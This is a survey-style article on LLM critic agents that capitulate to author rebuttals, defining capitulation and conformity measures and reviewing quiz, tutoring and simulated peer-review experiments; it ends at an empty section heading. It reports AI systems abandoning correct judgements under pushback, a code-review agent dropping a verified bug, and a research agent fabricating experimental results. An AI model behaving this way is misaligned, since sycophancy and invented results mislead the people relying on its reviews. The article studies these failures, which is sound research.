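# Conformity and capitulation of language-model critics facing author rebuttals

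## When is a critic's change of mind a capitulation?

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, also work as agents. Developers give a model a task and some tools, and the model chooses its own steps. Many automated research and coding systems pair two agents, an author and a critic. The author produces work, such as a paper or a change to a program, and the critic, which many papers call a reviewer, looks for errors in it. Some systems then let the author answer the criticism in a rebuttal before anyone acts on it.

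Rebuttals let an author answer mistaken objections, but they also let an author that is wrong persuade a critic to drop a correct one. An objection is valid if independent evidence shows it to be correct, and a critic capitulates when it withdraws a valid objection after a rebuttal that does not answer it. Two related terms in the literature are conformity, which means adopting the answer that other agents give because they give it, and sycophancy between agents, which means agreeing with another agent at the expense of accuracy or of one's assigned role.

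This matters more as people oversee less of the research process. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that carry research from idea to manuscript in one run, some of which use an automated reviewer to judge the manuscript. If nobody reads the exchange between author and critic, a withdrawn objection may leave no trace in the result.

### The exchange, and who plays the parts

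Suppose an author agent trains a program to sort patient records by diagnosis and reports that it gets 94 per cent of the test records right. The critic objects that some test records also appear in the training file, so the program may have memorised their answers. The author replies, "We removed duplicates," but provides no evidence, such as the script or a count of the records it deleted. The critic can keep the objection, withdraw it, or soften it, for example from a fatal flaw to a request for one more sentence in the appendix.

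The author's reply could be true without answering the criticism. Deleting duplicates within the training file does not remove a record that appears once there and once in the test file. A search for exact copies will also miss a copy with a changed date.

Published systems run this exchange under different rules. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a conference in which three reviewers score a paper from 1 to 10, simulated authors answer each review, and the reviewers revisit their assessments before a simulated area chair sums up. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), an author agent challenges every weakness that a reviewer agent raises. The exchange stops when the author gives a well-evidenced reply that the reviewer cannot counter, when both agree that the criticism is partly valid, or after three rounds if the combined score for validity and evidence is too low. Under the first of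 these stopping rules, a critic that gives up easily ends the dispute in the author's favour, even if its criticism was correct.

Both roles often run on one base model (the trained model underlying an agent), whose weights do not change with the role the prompt assigns. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a system that looks for a paper's unstated limitations, shows how little a role requires. Its prompt tells the model that it wrote the paper, that a sceptical reviewer will raise a concern, and that it must ground its response in the paper. A different prompt could assign the same model the reviewer's role.

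Cost is one reason for sharing a model across roles. Li and colleagues ran all the review roles on DeepSeek-R1, which they chose because it reviewed well at a much lower price. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes a shared model as typical of systems in which agents debate whether a research claim is sound, and notes that different prompts cannot change the model's weights.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists four kinds of independence for a critic: it has not seen the conversation that produced the work, it reviews in a single pass with no memory of earlier rounds, it is not subordinate to the author, and it runs on a different model. Even if it runs on a different model, a critic that reads a rebuttal is no longer reviewing in a single pass, because it must read its own earlier objection together with the reply, and it also sees the author's account of the work.

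### Four outcomes

If we ignore cases where the critic softens its objection, the critic either withdraws the objection or keeps it, and the objection is either still valid after the rebuttal or not.

| | Critic withdraws | Critic keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Objection valid, and the rebuttal does not answer it** | Capitulation: the leak is real, and the critic accepts "we removed duplicates" | Objection rightly kept: the critic asks for the script and its output |
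| **Objection wrong, or the rebuttal has answered it** | Justified concession: the author shows that the two files share no records, and the critic drops the point | Stubbornness: the critic has the same proof and still calls the result contaminated |

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) documents a real case of capitulation in a code-review system where one agent writes a review and defends it against a second agent that audits it. The reviewing agent had approved a code change, and the auditing agent raised a concern about a bug, which the researchers verified by hand. The reviewing agent replied with a general argument that cited no code. The auditing agent then switched its verdict to agreement, and the final review omitted the bug. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

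The lower left of the table can include lucky concessions. Suppose the training file really was clean, and the critic withdrew its objection when the author said only "we removed duplicates". That counts as a justified concession, although the critic had no better reason to believe the author than if the file had been contaminated. It takes many outcomes to distinguish a careful critic from a lucky one, because a critic that gives in to any confident reply will drop its valid objections about as readily as its wrong ones.

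A low withdrawal rate is poor evidence of a good critic, because a critic that never withdraws anything never capitulates but is useless when the author has a real answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) shows this problem in current models that answer questions about images. After 32,270 challenges, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of giving in to false assertions and also the lowest rate of accepting corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely but accepted far more corrections, a difference that the capitulation rate alone would miss. The challenges were assertions about a picture, and no author was defending its own work, but the capitulation rate has the same limitation for critics.

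Some well-known measurements don't clearly separate justified changes of mind from capitulation. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval, a 2025 test in which a model answers a question and then faces a counter-argument, for counting every change between right and wrong answers as sycophancy. SycEval reports changes in each direction separately but includes both in its headline rate. By that count, a critic that dropped a wrong objection after seeing the author's script and its output would be sycophantic.

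### The measures

The cleanest set of definitions comes from quiz questions. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had a model answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged it with an answer that another model had given. When the first answer was right, the challenge was wrong. When the first answer was wrong, they took the challenge from a model that had answered correctly. They then computed how often the model adopted the challenge in each case:

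$$F_c = 100 \cdot P(\text{adopts the challenge} \mid \text{first answer right})$$

$$F_i = 100 \cdot P(\text{adopts the challenge} \mid \text{first answer wrong})$$

$$\text{correction rate} = F_i - F_c$$

For a critic, a right first answer corresponds to a valid objection, and adopting the challenge corresponds to withdrawing the objection. F_c is then the capitulation rate and F_i the rate of justified concession. A high correction rate means that most of the objections the critic withdraws are invalid. A critic that withdraws all of its objections or none of them scores zero.

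Take two invented critics that each raise 100 objections, 60 valid and 40 wrong, and assume that no rebuttal answers a valid one.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid objections withdrawn, of 60 | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong objections withdrawn, of 40 | 24 | 2 |
| F_c | 25% | 10% |
| F_i | 60% | 5% |
| Correction rate | +35 points | −5 points |
| Valid share of the objections that remain | 74% (45 of 61) | 59% (54 of 92) |

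The rebuttals did nothing useful for Critic B's list of objections, which went from 60 per cent valid to slightly less. Critic B looks much steadier than Critic A because it withdraws only 8 objections in 100, but Critic A's list improved a good deal.

I would not call A the better critic in every setting, though, and we can't choose between them on correction rate alone. A drops nine more valid objections than B, but also 22 more wrong ones. If missing a real leak is more than about two and a half times as bad as chasing a false one, B is the better choice.

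The overall withdrawal rate is also flawed because it depends on how many of the objections were valid. If Critic A had raised 80 valid and 20 wrong objections and withdrawn each kind at the same rate as before, it would have withdrawn 32 instead of 39. Kim and Khashabi avoided most of this problem by building question sets in which about half of the first answers were right.

The conformity rate comes from experiments with groups. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put each question to a model twice, once alone and once under group pressure, for instance after six scripted agents had all given the same wrong answer. The rate is the share of questions that the model gets right alone and wrong under pressure:

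$$\text{conformity rate} = \frac{\text{number right alone and wrong under pressure}}{\text{number right alone}}$$

They also computed the reverse rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong alone but right when the six agents give the correct answer. The two rates need to be read together, just like F_c and F_i. Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024, switched to the group's answer 98.7 per cent of the time when the group was right and 95.3 per cent when it was wrong, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the answer was correct.

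The conformity rate counts any wrong answer under pressure, while F_c counts only the answer that the challenger proposed. Unlike F_c, the conformity rate can also include cases where the scripted agents answer first and the model has no stated position to withdraw. A critic facing a rebuttal has already written its objection, so a conformity rate is at best indirect evidence about capitulation.

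Two more measures describe whole discussions. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied multi-agent debate, a procedure in which several model instances answer, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. They start from debates in which the agents disagree and at least one of them is right. Disagreement collapse is the failure to get from there to agreement on the correct answer:

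$$\text{disagreement collapse rate} = \frac{\text{number of these debates that do not end in correct agreement}}{\text{number of debates that start with disagreement and someone right}}$$

The negative agreement rate looks at single rounds:

$$\text{negative agreement rate} = \frac{\text{number of these rounds after which nobody is right}}{\text{number of rounds with disagreement and someone right}}$$

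Suppose ten two-agent debates each start with one agent right and have one round of revision. Four end with both agents right, three with both on the same wrong answer, one with two different wrong answers, and two with the original disagreement unchanged. The disagreement collapse rate is 60 per cent and the negative agreement rate is 40 per cent.

The gap between those figures is the pair of debates in which nobody gave way. If the critic insists on the leak to the end, and the author insists to the end that there is none, the disagreement collapse rate records a failure. It is a failure of the pair to reach the truth, but the critic did exactly what one would want of it. A high collapse rate therefore can't show that critics capitulate. (Where a judge closes the debate the problem disappears, since the judge has to pick an answer, and the rate then measures how often the judge picks a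 wrong one.)

Yao and colleagues' formula for the negative agreement rate measures the state of the whole group, although they present it as a measure of how often an individual agent abandons a correct position. If two of three agents are right and one of those two gives in, the formula does not count the change, because the other is still right.

### Where the counts mislead

All of these measures depend on who was right, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. Quiz questions come with an answer key. For the leak, someone has to compare the two files or run a test that doesn't depend on either agent's word. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes such a test for AI systems that do research. The researchers corrupted a known share of the labels in the test data, which limits the accuracy a system can honestly reach. With a tenth of the labels corrupted,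 the limit is 90 per cent, and a system that reports a score well above that has probably seen the test answers.

Checks of this kind are rare in practice. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that none of the LLM-based ones had an externally validated check inside its loop. Only 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewers reliably rejected papers that research agents drafted, but the researchers could not establish how accurate the reviews were.

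Even when the facts about the files are known, someone must judge whether the rebuttal answered the objection. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a test of this judgement, Rebuttal Bench, from public peer-review threads. A model must mark whether each claim in the authors' reply resolves the weakness the reviewer raised. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 out of 100 on the version built with detailed human guidance. That version has only ten tasks, and the selection procedure favoured versions on which another model did badly, so the score is weak evidence of how well Opus 5 would judge ordinary rebuttals. It does suggest that we can't simply treat a strong current model's judgements as correct.

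*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) points out that a model can apologise and grant that the user has a point without changing its claim. A critic that writes "you're right, thanks for clarifying" but still lists the leak as grounds for rejection has not withdrawn its objection. Other replies commit to no answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) separates these "abandonments" from "flips" to a wrong answer, because combining them can reverse which of two conditions looks worse. At least half of the replies initially counted as abandonments were responses to the wording of the pushback, in which the model had not really taken back its answer. Anyone who counts withdrawals has to decide beforehand how to classify "I can't verify this from the paper."

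Researchers usually have another model classify these changes of mind, and it makes some errors. Aamir and Bin Adil's model judge agreed with one of the two researchers on 81 per cent of 200 replies, though it only had to identify the answer each reply committed to. Yao and colleagues give GPT-5-mini the much vaguer task of rating, from 0 to 100, how far an agent echoes the others instead of reasoning independently. Their "sycophancy score" is best read as GPT-5-mini's judgement of the transcript, since an agent that changes its answer because the other side had the better argument may look a lot like one that just went along.

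It also matters whether the critic had evidence for its objection. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that on hard puzzles, models conceded in 3.5 per cent of conversations about items they could solve reliably and in 35.5 per cent of those about items they could not solve. A single flip rate combines the two. A critic that found forty matching records in the two files is like a model that has solved the puzzle. One that objected because papers of this sort often have data leakage is closer to guessing, but if its guess is right, withdrawing the objection still counts as a capitulation.

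Finally, some critics would change their answer if merely asked again. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, compared with 15 to 34 per cent when the user asserted something false. Aamir and Bin Adil found that running the same model with less precise arithmetic changed about one outcome label in ten, with no change to the conversation.

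Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, build the remedy into their definition. They count as capitulation only the extra abandonment beyond what follows a neutral remark, such as a user's mention of having looked at the question again that evening:

$$\text{capitulation} = P(\text{abandons} \mid \text{challenge}) - P(\text{abandons} \mid \text{neutral remark})$$

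The subtraction can be large. One early training snapshot of OLMo-3 7B abandoned its verdict after the neutral remark with an average probability of 0.46. Huang and Cai use "capitulation" more broadly than in the table above. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves and tested both possible verdicts on every item, so their figure includes cases in which the model gave up a wrong verdict. Measuring how "we removed duplicates" affects a critic would require both a neutral message for comparison and a separate count for valid objections.

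## How often does a single model abandon a correct judgement when challenged?

Most of the evidence comes from conversations between one model and one challenger, usually a simulated user. In the most complete set of measurements, from 2025, models gave up 45 per cent of their correct quiz answers after reading another model's mistaken reasoning. The best current models give way much less often on problems they can solve, but some others still do so about half the time.

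### A wrong argument from another model

The 45 per cent figure comes from a quiz experiment by Kim and Khashabi. They took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets covering common sense, logic, medicine and a range of academic subjects. Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 answered them with step-by-step reasoning: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1 and three of Meta's Llama models.

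The challenges were other models' own answers and reasoning, so the wrong arguments are ordinary mistakes, not text written to mislead. A mistaken author agent would probably send a critic the same kind of text. The procedure also selects contested questions, because a question that every model got right could not produce a challenge.

Kim and Khashabi then varied how the challenge reached the model. In one condition there was no conversation at all: the model saw the question and both answers side by side, and had to judge which was more accurate. The table gives averages over the eight models. (The first two figures for the judge are averages of the published rates for each model, and rounding explains differences of a tenth of a point.)

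| Form of the challenge | Right answers abandoned (F_c) | Wrong answers abandoned (F_i) | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the model judges both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Reasoning with half the sentences cut | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Answer only, in a formal request to assess it | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
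| A short remark on where the two arguments part | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

In every row, the models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. But the share of right answers abandoned ranged from 16 to 76 per cent, while the correction rate stayed between 15 and 25 points. The form of the challenge had a large effect on how readily a model changed its answer, but a much smaller effect on how well it distinguished good challenges from bad ones.

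Two of the challenges contain only an answer, yet oddly, "The answer should be C" overturned more than four times as many right answers as the formal version. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive wording. That may be right, but the formal version also includes an instruction to take the earlier analysis into account, and a model could treat "The answer should be C" as an instruction about what to write. A rebuttal consisting of what the critic's verdict should be, with no argument for it, would be ambiguous in the same way.

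When given the full reasoning, the eight models abandoned an average of 45 per cent of their right answers, but they fell into two groups. Four abandoned between 21 and 28 per cent, and the other four between 50 and 80 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate, at 20.8 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B the highest, at 80.3 per cent.

Seven of the eight models gave way more in conversation than as judges of the same two answers, though DeepSeek-V3's difference was small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1 lost 23.5 per cent of its right answers in conversation and 13.4 per cent as a judge, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 80.3 and 43.4 per cent. GPT-4o mini lost fewer in conversation (26.8 per cent) than as a judge (35.7 per cent). Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model present the dispute as an evaluation in a new session, but with GPT-4o mini this would apparently have made capitulation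 more likely.

Better arguments persuaded more often. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 319 pairs of arguments, giving each argument up to 25 points. When the challenged model abandoned its judgement, the challenger's argument scored 0.89 points higher on average, and when it kept its judgement, its own argument scored 2.58 points higher. The scores varied by six or seven points in both groups, so plenty of poor arguments must have won.

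The models seldom apologised when they changed their answers. According to Kim and Khashabi, they altered or discarded their original reasoning to fit the challenge. If a critic does the same, its log will contain a reason for the withdrawal, and someone skimming the log may well mistake the withdrawal for a justified concession.

### What those rates would do to a list of objections

Suppose a critic raises 100 objections, 70 of them valid, and withdraws them at the average rates for full reasoning. It would keep about 38 of the 70 valid objections and 10 of the 30 invalid ones. The valid share of its list would rise from 70 to 79 per cent, but it would have withdrawn almost half of its valid objections.

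| | Valid objections left, of 70 | Invalid objections left, of 30 | Valid share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebuttal | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Judged side by side | 48 | 13 | 78% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 38 | 10 | 79% |
| Bare assertion | 17 | 2 | 89% |

(The shares use unrounded counts.)

After a bare assertion, the critic withdraws three quarters of its valid objections, but the objections it keeps are more often sound than after any other kind of rebuttal. A team that checked only the remaining objections would conclude that rebuttals improve the critic and that bare assertions improve it most, even though bare assertions do the most damage. Detecting the loss requires checking the withdrawn objections too.

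With full reasoning, the exchange removes about 20 invalid objections but also 32 valid ones. This is worthwhile only if chasing a false objection does at least 1.6 times as much harm as missing a real one. In most research I expect missing a real objection to do more harm, in which case this critic's users would do better without any rebuttal.

This illustration is not a forecast, because the starting figure of 70 per cent is invented and nobody has shown that models abandon objections to a paper at the same rate as quiz answers.

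### Longer answers and invented citations

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions, without using multiple choice. The researchers challenged each answer, arguing for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong.

The rebuttals came in four strengths. The weakest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. The second added a claim to authority, the third a justification, and the fourth a citation with an abstract. A small model, Llama 3 8B, made up this supporting material without access to the original question.

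In 14.66 per cent of 15,345 usable replies, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in 43.52 per cent it switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The overall "sycophancy" rate of 58.19 per cent counts both kinds of switch, so most of it comes from models accepting a correct answer.

The 14.66 per cent is a share of all replies, including those where the model had no right answer to abandon, so it is not directly comparable with Kim and Khashabi's 45 per cent. The helpful reversals, 43.52 per cent of replies, all began with a wrong answer, so at most 56.48 per cent of replies followed a right one. The models therefore abandoned a right answer in at least 26 per cent of the cases where they had one (14.66 divided by 56.48), and the true rate could be much higher.

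About three quarters of the harmful reversals (1,719 of 2,250) came from the medical questions. This is worrying because medical advice is more like a reviewer's comment than an algebra answer is, but medical advice is also harder to grade. GPT-4o was used to grade each reply as correct or incorrect, and a human checked only 20 of those grades in each subject.

Fanous and colleagues also compared challenges made within the conversation with challenges made in a fresh one, where the user said in advance that the expected answer was wrong. For medicine, the results were about the same. For algebra, the advance challenge produced more reversals overall (61.75 against 56.52 per cent) and more than twice as many harmful ones (8.13 against 3.54 per cent).

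This differs from Kim and Khashabi's finding that models did better outside the conversation, probably because their judge read both answers, whereas a model in SycEval's fresh conversation saw the objection without its own earlier answer. A new session probably helps only if it includes the model's original argument.

Rebuttals with a citation and abstract led to harmful reversals most often and helpful ones least often, while plain statements that the answer was wrong led to helpful reversals most often. Gemini was the exception, with no significant difference between the four types of rebuttal. An author agent can easily add references to a rebuttal, and a critic that can't look them up has no way to tell real ones from invented ones.

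The problem predates the models of 2024 and 2025. According to Kim and Khashabi's summary, Laban and colleagues' 2023 FlipFlop experiment challenged ten models with remarks that expressed disagreement without giving reasons, and overall accuracy always fell.

### Do the older rates still hold?

They don't hold for the best current models, at least on problems with a definite answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model first solved the problems itself. In a separate run, it saw a correct solution from a simulated student, who insisted that the solution was wrong, said that friends, the professor and the textbook all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was.

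Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6 per cent of the time on problems it had solved. The rate was 12.4 per cent across the ten proprietary models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the worst at 25.5 per cent. It was 34.6 per cent across the three open-weight models, and GLM-5.3-Flash reached 50.0 per cent.

A model's ability to solve the problems was a poor predictor of how often it would confirm correct solutions under pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 per cent of the problems, second only to GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed 78 per cent of the correct solutions under pressure. Claude Fable 5.1 solved fewer problems, 86 per cent, but confirmed 92.5 per cent of the correct solutions.

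The student in this test argues that good work is bad, whereas an author rebutting a critic argues that bad work is good. When Apostolakis and colleagues planted an error, the student only asked whether the work was correct, and every model found at least 90 per cent of the errors. They did not test a student who insisted that flawed work was right, which is the case closest to a rebuttal. They also did not include a neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may not be due to the pressure.

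As a control, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with and without the user's pushback and counted only the difference. One of their tasks asks whether a counter in a simple program passes a threshold after a given number of rounds, so each change of answer is either a correction or a new mistake.

When a fairly confident user gave the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its wrong answers far more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points. It did so largely by reworking the problem. Under most of the civil challenges, 70 to 91 per cent of its replies contained fresh calculation, compared with 15 per cent without pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 68 to 75 points more often under the same pressure, usually without visible calculation, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. None of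 the eight models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones under any form of challenge.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the length of reply a model may write affects how often it corrects wrong answers relative to how often it abandons right ones. It also reports that even an uninformative challenge can prompt useful rethinking if the model has room to reason. Kim and Khashabi's formal challenges allowed only a single-letter reply, which left the models no chance to recalculate, so the 45 per cent figure may overstate the rate for the same models given space to reason. However, their casual challenges show that wording alone can change the figure substantially.

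Rethinking also helps only if the model has something to recompute, and there may be little to recompute when it simply remembers or misremembers a fact. In *Not One Belief* (2026), which deals with conversational question answering, empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones and did not correct wrong answers.

Two other sets of results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, individual models reversed between 13 and 27.5 per cent of their initially correct judgements in response to a user's false claims. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, reversed 18 per cent.

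*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of giving a model a wrong suggestion. Performance fell most when the suggestion was a wrong justification written by another model, the best performer among those that got the exercise wrong. The relative drop was 34 per cent, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for the other two. The suggestion came with the exercise, so the models had no earlier answer to defend. The setup still resembles an author agent's rebuttal, which is also a justification written by a model, often a strong one.

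### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it, but these cards give limited information about how models respond to pushback. The seven-point safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects such as cyber capability, jailbreaks and alignment, but does not mention sycophancy. A press report, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), says that Anthropic's expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", even though its sycophancy scores were close to those of earlier models. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the other results. A model can score well on average and still have a weakness that people notice as soon as they argue with it.

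In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang tested both models on short moral stories and found that which model moved less depended on how the user objected. When the user tentatively questioned the verdict without offering another, Sonnet 5 moved by 4.0 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 15.2. When the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 2.9. The stories have no answer key, so these figures don't show whether the models were wrong to move.

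The reversal extended beyond those two. Across ten models, the ranking under stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under bare challenges (the average correlation was −0.01). A developer choosing a critic by its published sycophancy score would need to know which kind of pushback the test used. A rebuttal usually combines the two kinds, disputing the objection and asserting that the work is fine.

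### From a quiz to a review

No experiment described here has an author defending its own work to a critic, and the differences don't all push in the same direction.

A multiple-choice test limits the model to a few options, one of which is correct, and the challenger often names a specific alternative. A critic has no fixed options and can soften an objection or ask for more evidence, which a count of changed answers would not capture. Outright capitulation could therefore be rarer in reviewing, even if critics still weaken valid objections.

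The challengers were also users or simulated students, whom chatbots are meant to help. A critic is instructed to find faults, and it may know that the rebuttal comes from the author, who has an interest in dismissing them. This might make the critic harder to sway, but none of these experiments tested that by varying who the challenger was supposed to be.

Most of the tests stop after one challenge, but a dispute in DIAGPaper can last three rounds. SycEval offers limited evidence on repeated challenges. In 78.5 per cent of its four-rebuttal sequences, the model's behaviour changed at most once, so a critic that withdraws an objection early may not return to it later.

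Objections are often matters of judgement, which probably makes a model more likely to abandon them when challenged. On the moral stories, Huang and Zhang found that pushback moved verdicts by almost 40 points more where a model's repeated answers were divided than where they all agreed. A model's answers are likely to be divided more often on whether a sample is too small to support a conclusion than on an arithmetic problem.

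A model may be less likely to abandon a correct judgement when its earlier answer includes the reasoning. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a full and correct derivation, the model abandoned it only 4 to 6 points more often with pushback than without. The difference was 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer gave only the result and the verdict. The effect did not clearly recur on new problems, and under bare challenges a derivation containing an error also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer.

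Finally, the models that corrected themselves well in these tests could redo the calculation from the question itself, but a critic often lacks the information to check an author's reply. If the author replies "We removed duplicates" and the critic has no access to the training and test files, it can only decide whether to believe the author.

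## Do reviewers of papers and code drop valid objections after the author replies?

A reviewer of a paper can usually read the manuscript and the author's reply but not the author's files. In the experiment closest to the question, two AI reviewers raised their scores for most papers after a confident rebuttal that offered no new evidence. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't give a capitulation rate, because the experiment did not establish which of the original criticisms were right. The other studies of paper and code review report scores, shortened lists of weaknesses or developers' answers to comments. None of them counts how many valid objections reviewers maintain after an author agent replies.

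### Confident rebuttals without evidence

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They chose 25 at random from each of four groups: rejected papers, papers accepted as posters, and the two higher grades of acceptance, spotlight and oral. They removed anything that could identify the authors, then had two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, review each paper and score it from 0 to 10. Each model then received an automatically generated rebuttal that firmly contradicted its criticisms but added no evidence, and scored the paper again.

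Gemini's scores rose by 0.42 points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT 5.1's by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). No score fell. Wang and colleagues give the share of papers whose scores rose as 81 per cent in their text and 89 per cent in a figure caption, without explaining the difference.

A rise of half a point can change whether a paper is accepted, because many papers score close to the threshold. In LLM-REVal, the simulated conference described earlier, Li and colleagues accepted papers that averaged 6 or more, and the human-written papers averaged 5.94. Each paper's average covers seven scores: three from before the rebuttal, three from after it, and one from the area chair, who sums up the reviews. If the three later scores each rose by 0.53, the mean shift that Wang and colleagues found, the paper's average would rise by 0.23, enough to get a paper with a 5.8 accepted.

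Wang and colleagues describe the result as near-universal capitulation, but a score doesn't show which objections the reviewer dropped. A reviewer could keep every criticism but give each less weight, or drop only the mistaken ones.

Scores rose about as much for rejected papers as for papers accepted for oral presentation. A reviewer that checked each reply against the paper would presumably raise its scores less for rejected papers, where more of its criticisms were likely to be right. The similar rise suggests that the two models responded to a firm reply largely regardless of whether it was correct. This evidence is only suggestive, because a conference's decision is a loose guide to whether any single criticism is valid. A reviewer can be right about a data leak in an excellent paper, or reject a weak paper for the wrong reasons.

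In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had the papers' main claims rewritten in bolder language, and the same two models lowered their scores slightly, by 0.10 and 0.24 points. A general preference for confident prose therefore doesn't seem to explain why bold replies to the reviewers' own criticism raised scores.

The experiment compares the second score only with the first. Random variation can't explain the rise, because it would have lowered some scores and none fell. But a model might score a paper slightly higher whenever it is asked to score it again, and a neutral request to reconsider would have shown how much of the rise came from that. Rebuttals with good evidence would have been a useful comparison too. A half-point rise after empty rebuttals would be much less worrying if well-supported ones raised scores by two points than if they also raised them by half a point.

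Wang and colleagues also cite SycEval's reversal rates when they explain why rebuttals might sway a reviewer, but SycEval did not test reviewers.

### Simulated conferences

Jin and colleagues (2024) built AgentReview, a simulation in which language models play the reviewers, authors and area chairs of a conference, and found that rebuttals played a limited role. Partly for this reason, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) left rebuttals out of their own simulation in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*.

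Li and colleagues built LLM-REVal's review process on AgentReview. Scores from before the rebuttal still count towards the average, so a rebuttal could change a review without changing the outcome much. The author also answers a whole review at once, and the reviewer returns a single score, so the reviewer can drop an objection without the score changing.

A worked example from LLM-REVal shows the opposite case, in which a score changed but the objections remained. The paper was about the fairness of language models that make predictions from tables of data. Three reviewers gave it 6, 4 and 5 before the rebuttal and 6, 5 and 5 after it. The second reviewer wrote that the reply left the paper's core limitations unaddressed and that this led to a lower rating, yet raised the rating from 4 to 5. A researcher who counted only scores would record this reviewer as giving ground, even though the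 new text kept every major criticism.

The author in this example hardly defended the paper, either. It agreed with most of the criticisms and promised further analysis, more datasets and clearer explanations. The reviewers praised these plans but rightly noted that they did not change the current paper. The reviewers did not give in here even though one model played all the roles. But this is a single paper, and the author put little pressure on the reviewers because it conceded nearly everything.

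The larger score changes in LLM-REVal came from revisions to the papers rather than rebuttals. Li and colleagues took papers that the simulated conference had rejected, had a model rewrite them in response to the reviews, and submitted them again. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by a model, and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers written by people. Because the reviewer was reading a changed paper, a higher score could be justified.

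Some of the improvement was real. Two of the researchers compared the old and new versions of the model-written papers and agreed that 81 of 174 criticisms had led to better text, or 47 per cent. (The counts in their appendix add up to 194 criticisms, which would make it 42 per cent.)

Part of the rise probably came from how Li and colleagues chose the papers. They picked the ones that DeepSeek-R1 had scored low, and some of those scores would have been low by chance and would rise on any second reading. Scores from other models, which had no part in the selection, rose less for the same model-written papers. The average rose by 0.30 points for DeepSeek-R1, 0.19 for Qwen3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o, and did not rise for a small Gemini 2.5 model.

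The appendix also hints that criticisms can easily disappear without anyone arguing against them. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the revised papers, 117 criticisms of the original versions did not reappear. The researchers agreed that the revision had improved the text in 81 of these cases, so the other 36 (31 per cent) disappeared without an agreed improvement. The reviewer was writing a fresh review, so it did not withdraw anything, and some of the 36 may have been wrong in the first place. Still, an experiment on rebuttals has to allow for objections that a reviewer would have failed to repeat anyway.

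The model-written papers had a far more serious flaw than anything in those reviews. LLM-REVal's research agent predicted its experimental results because running the experiments would have taken too long. The simulated conference accepted 78 per cent of these papers in the first round, compared with 49 per cent of the human-written ones, and had accepted all the model-written papers after two rounds of revision. A reviewer could validly have objected that the results in every one of these papers were invented, but could not have proved it from the manuscript alone, and an author agent could have denied it with little risk.

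### When the author's reply removes the objection

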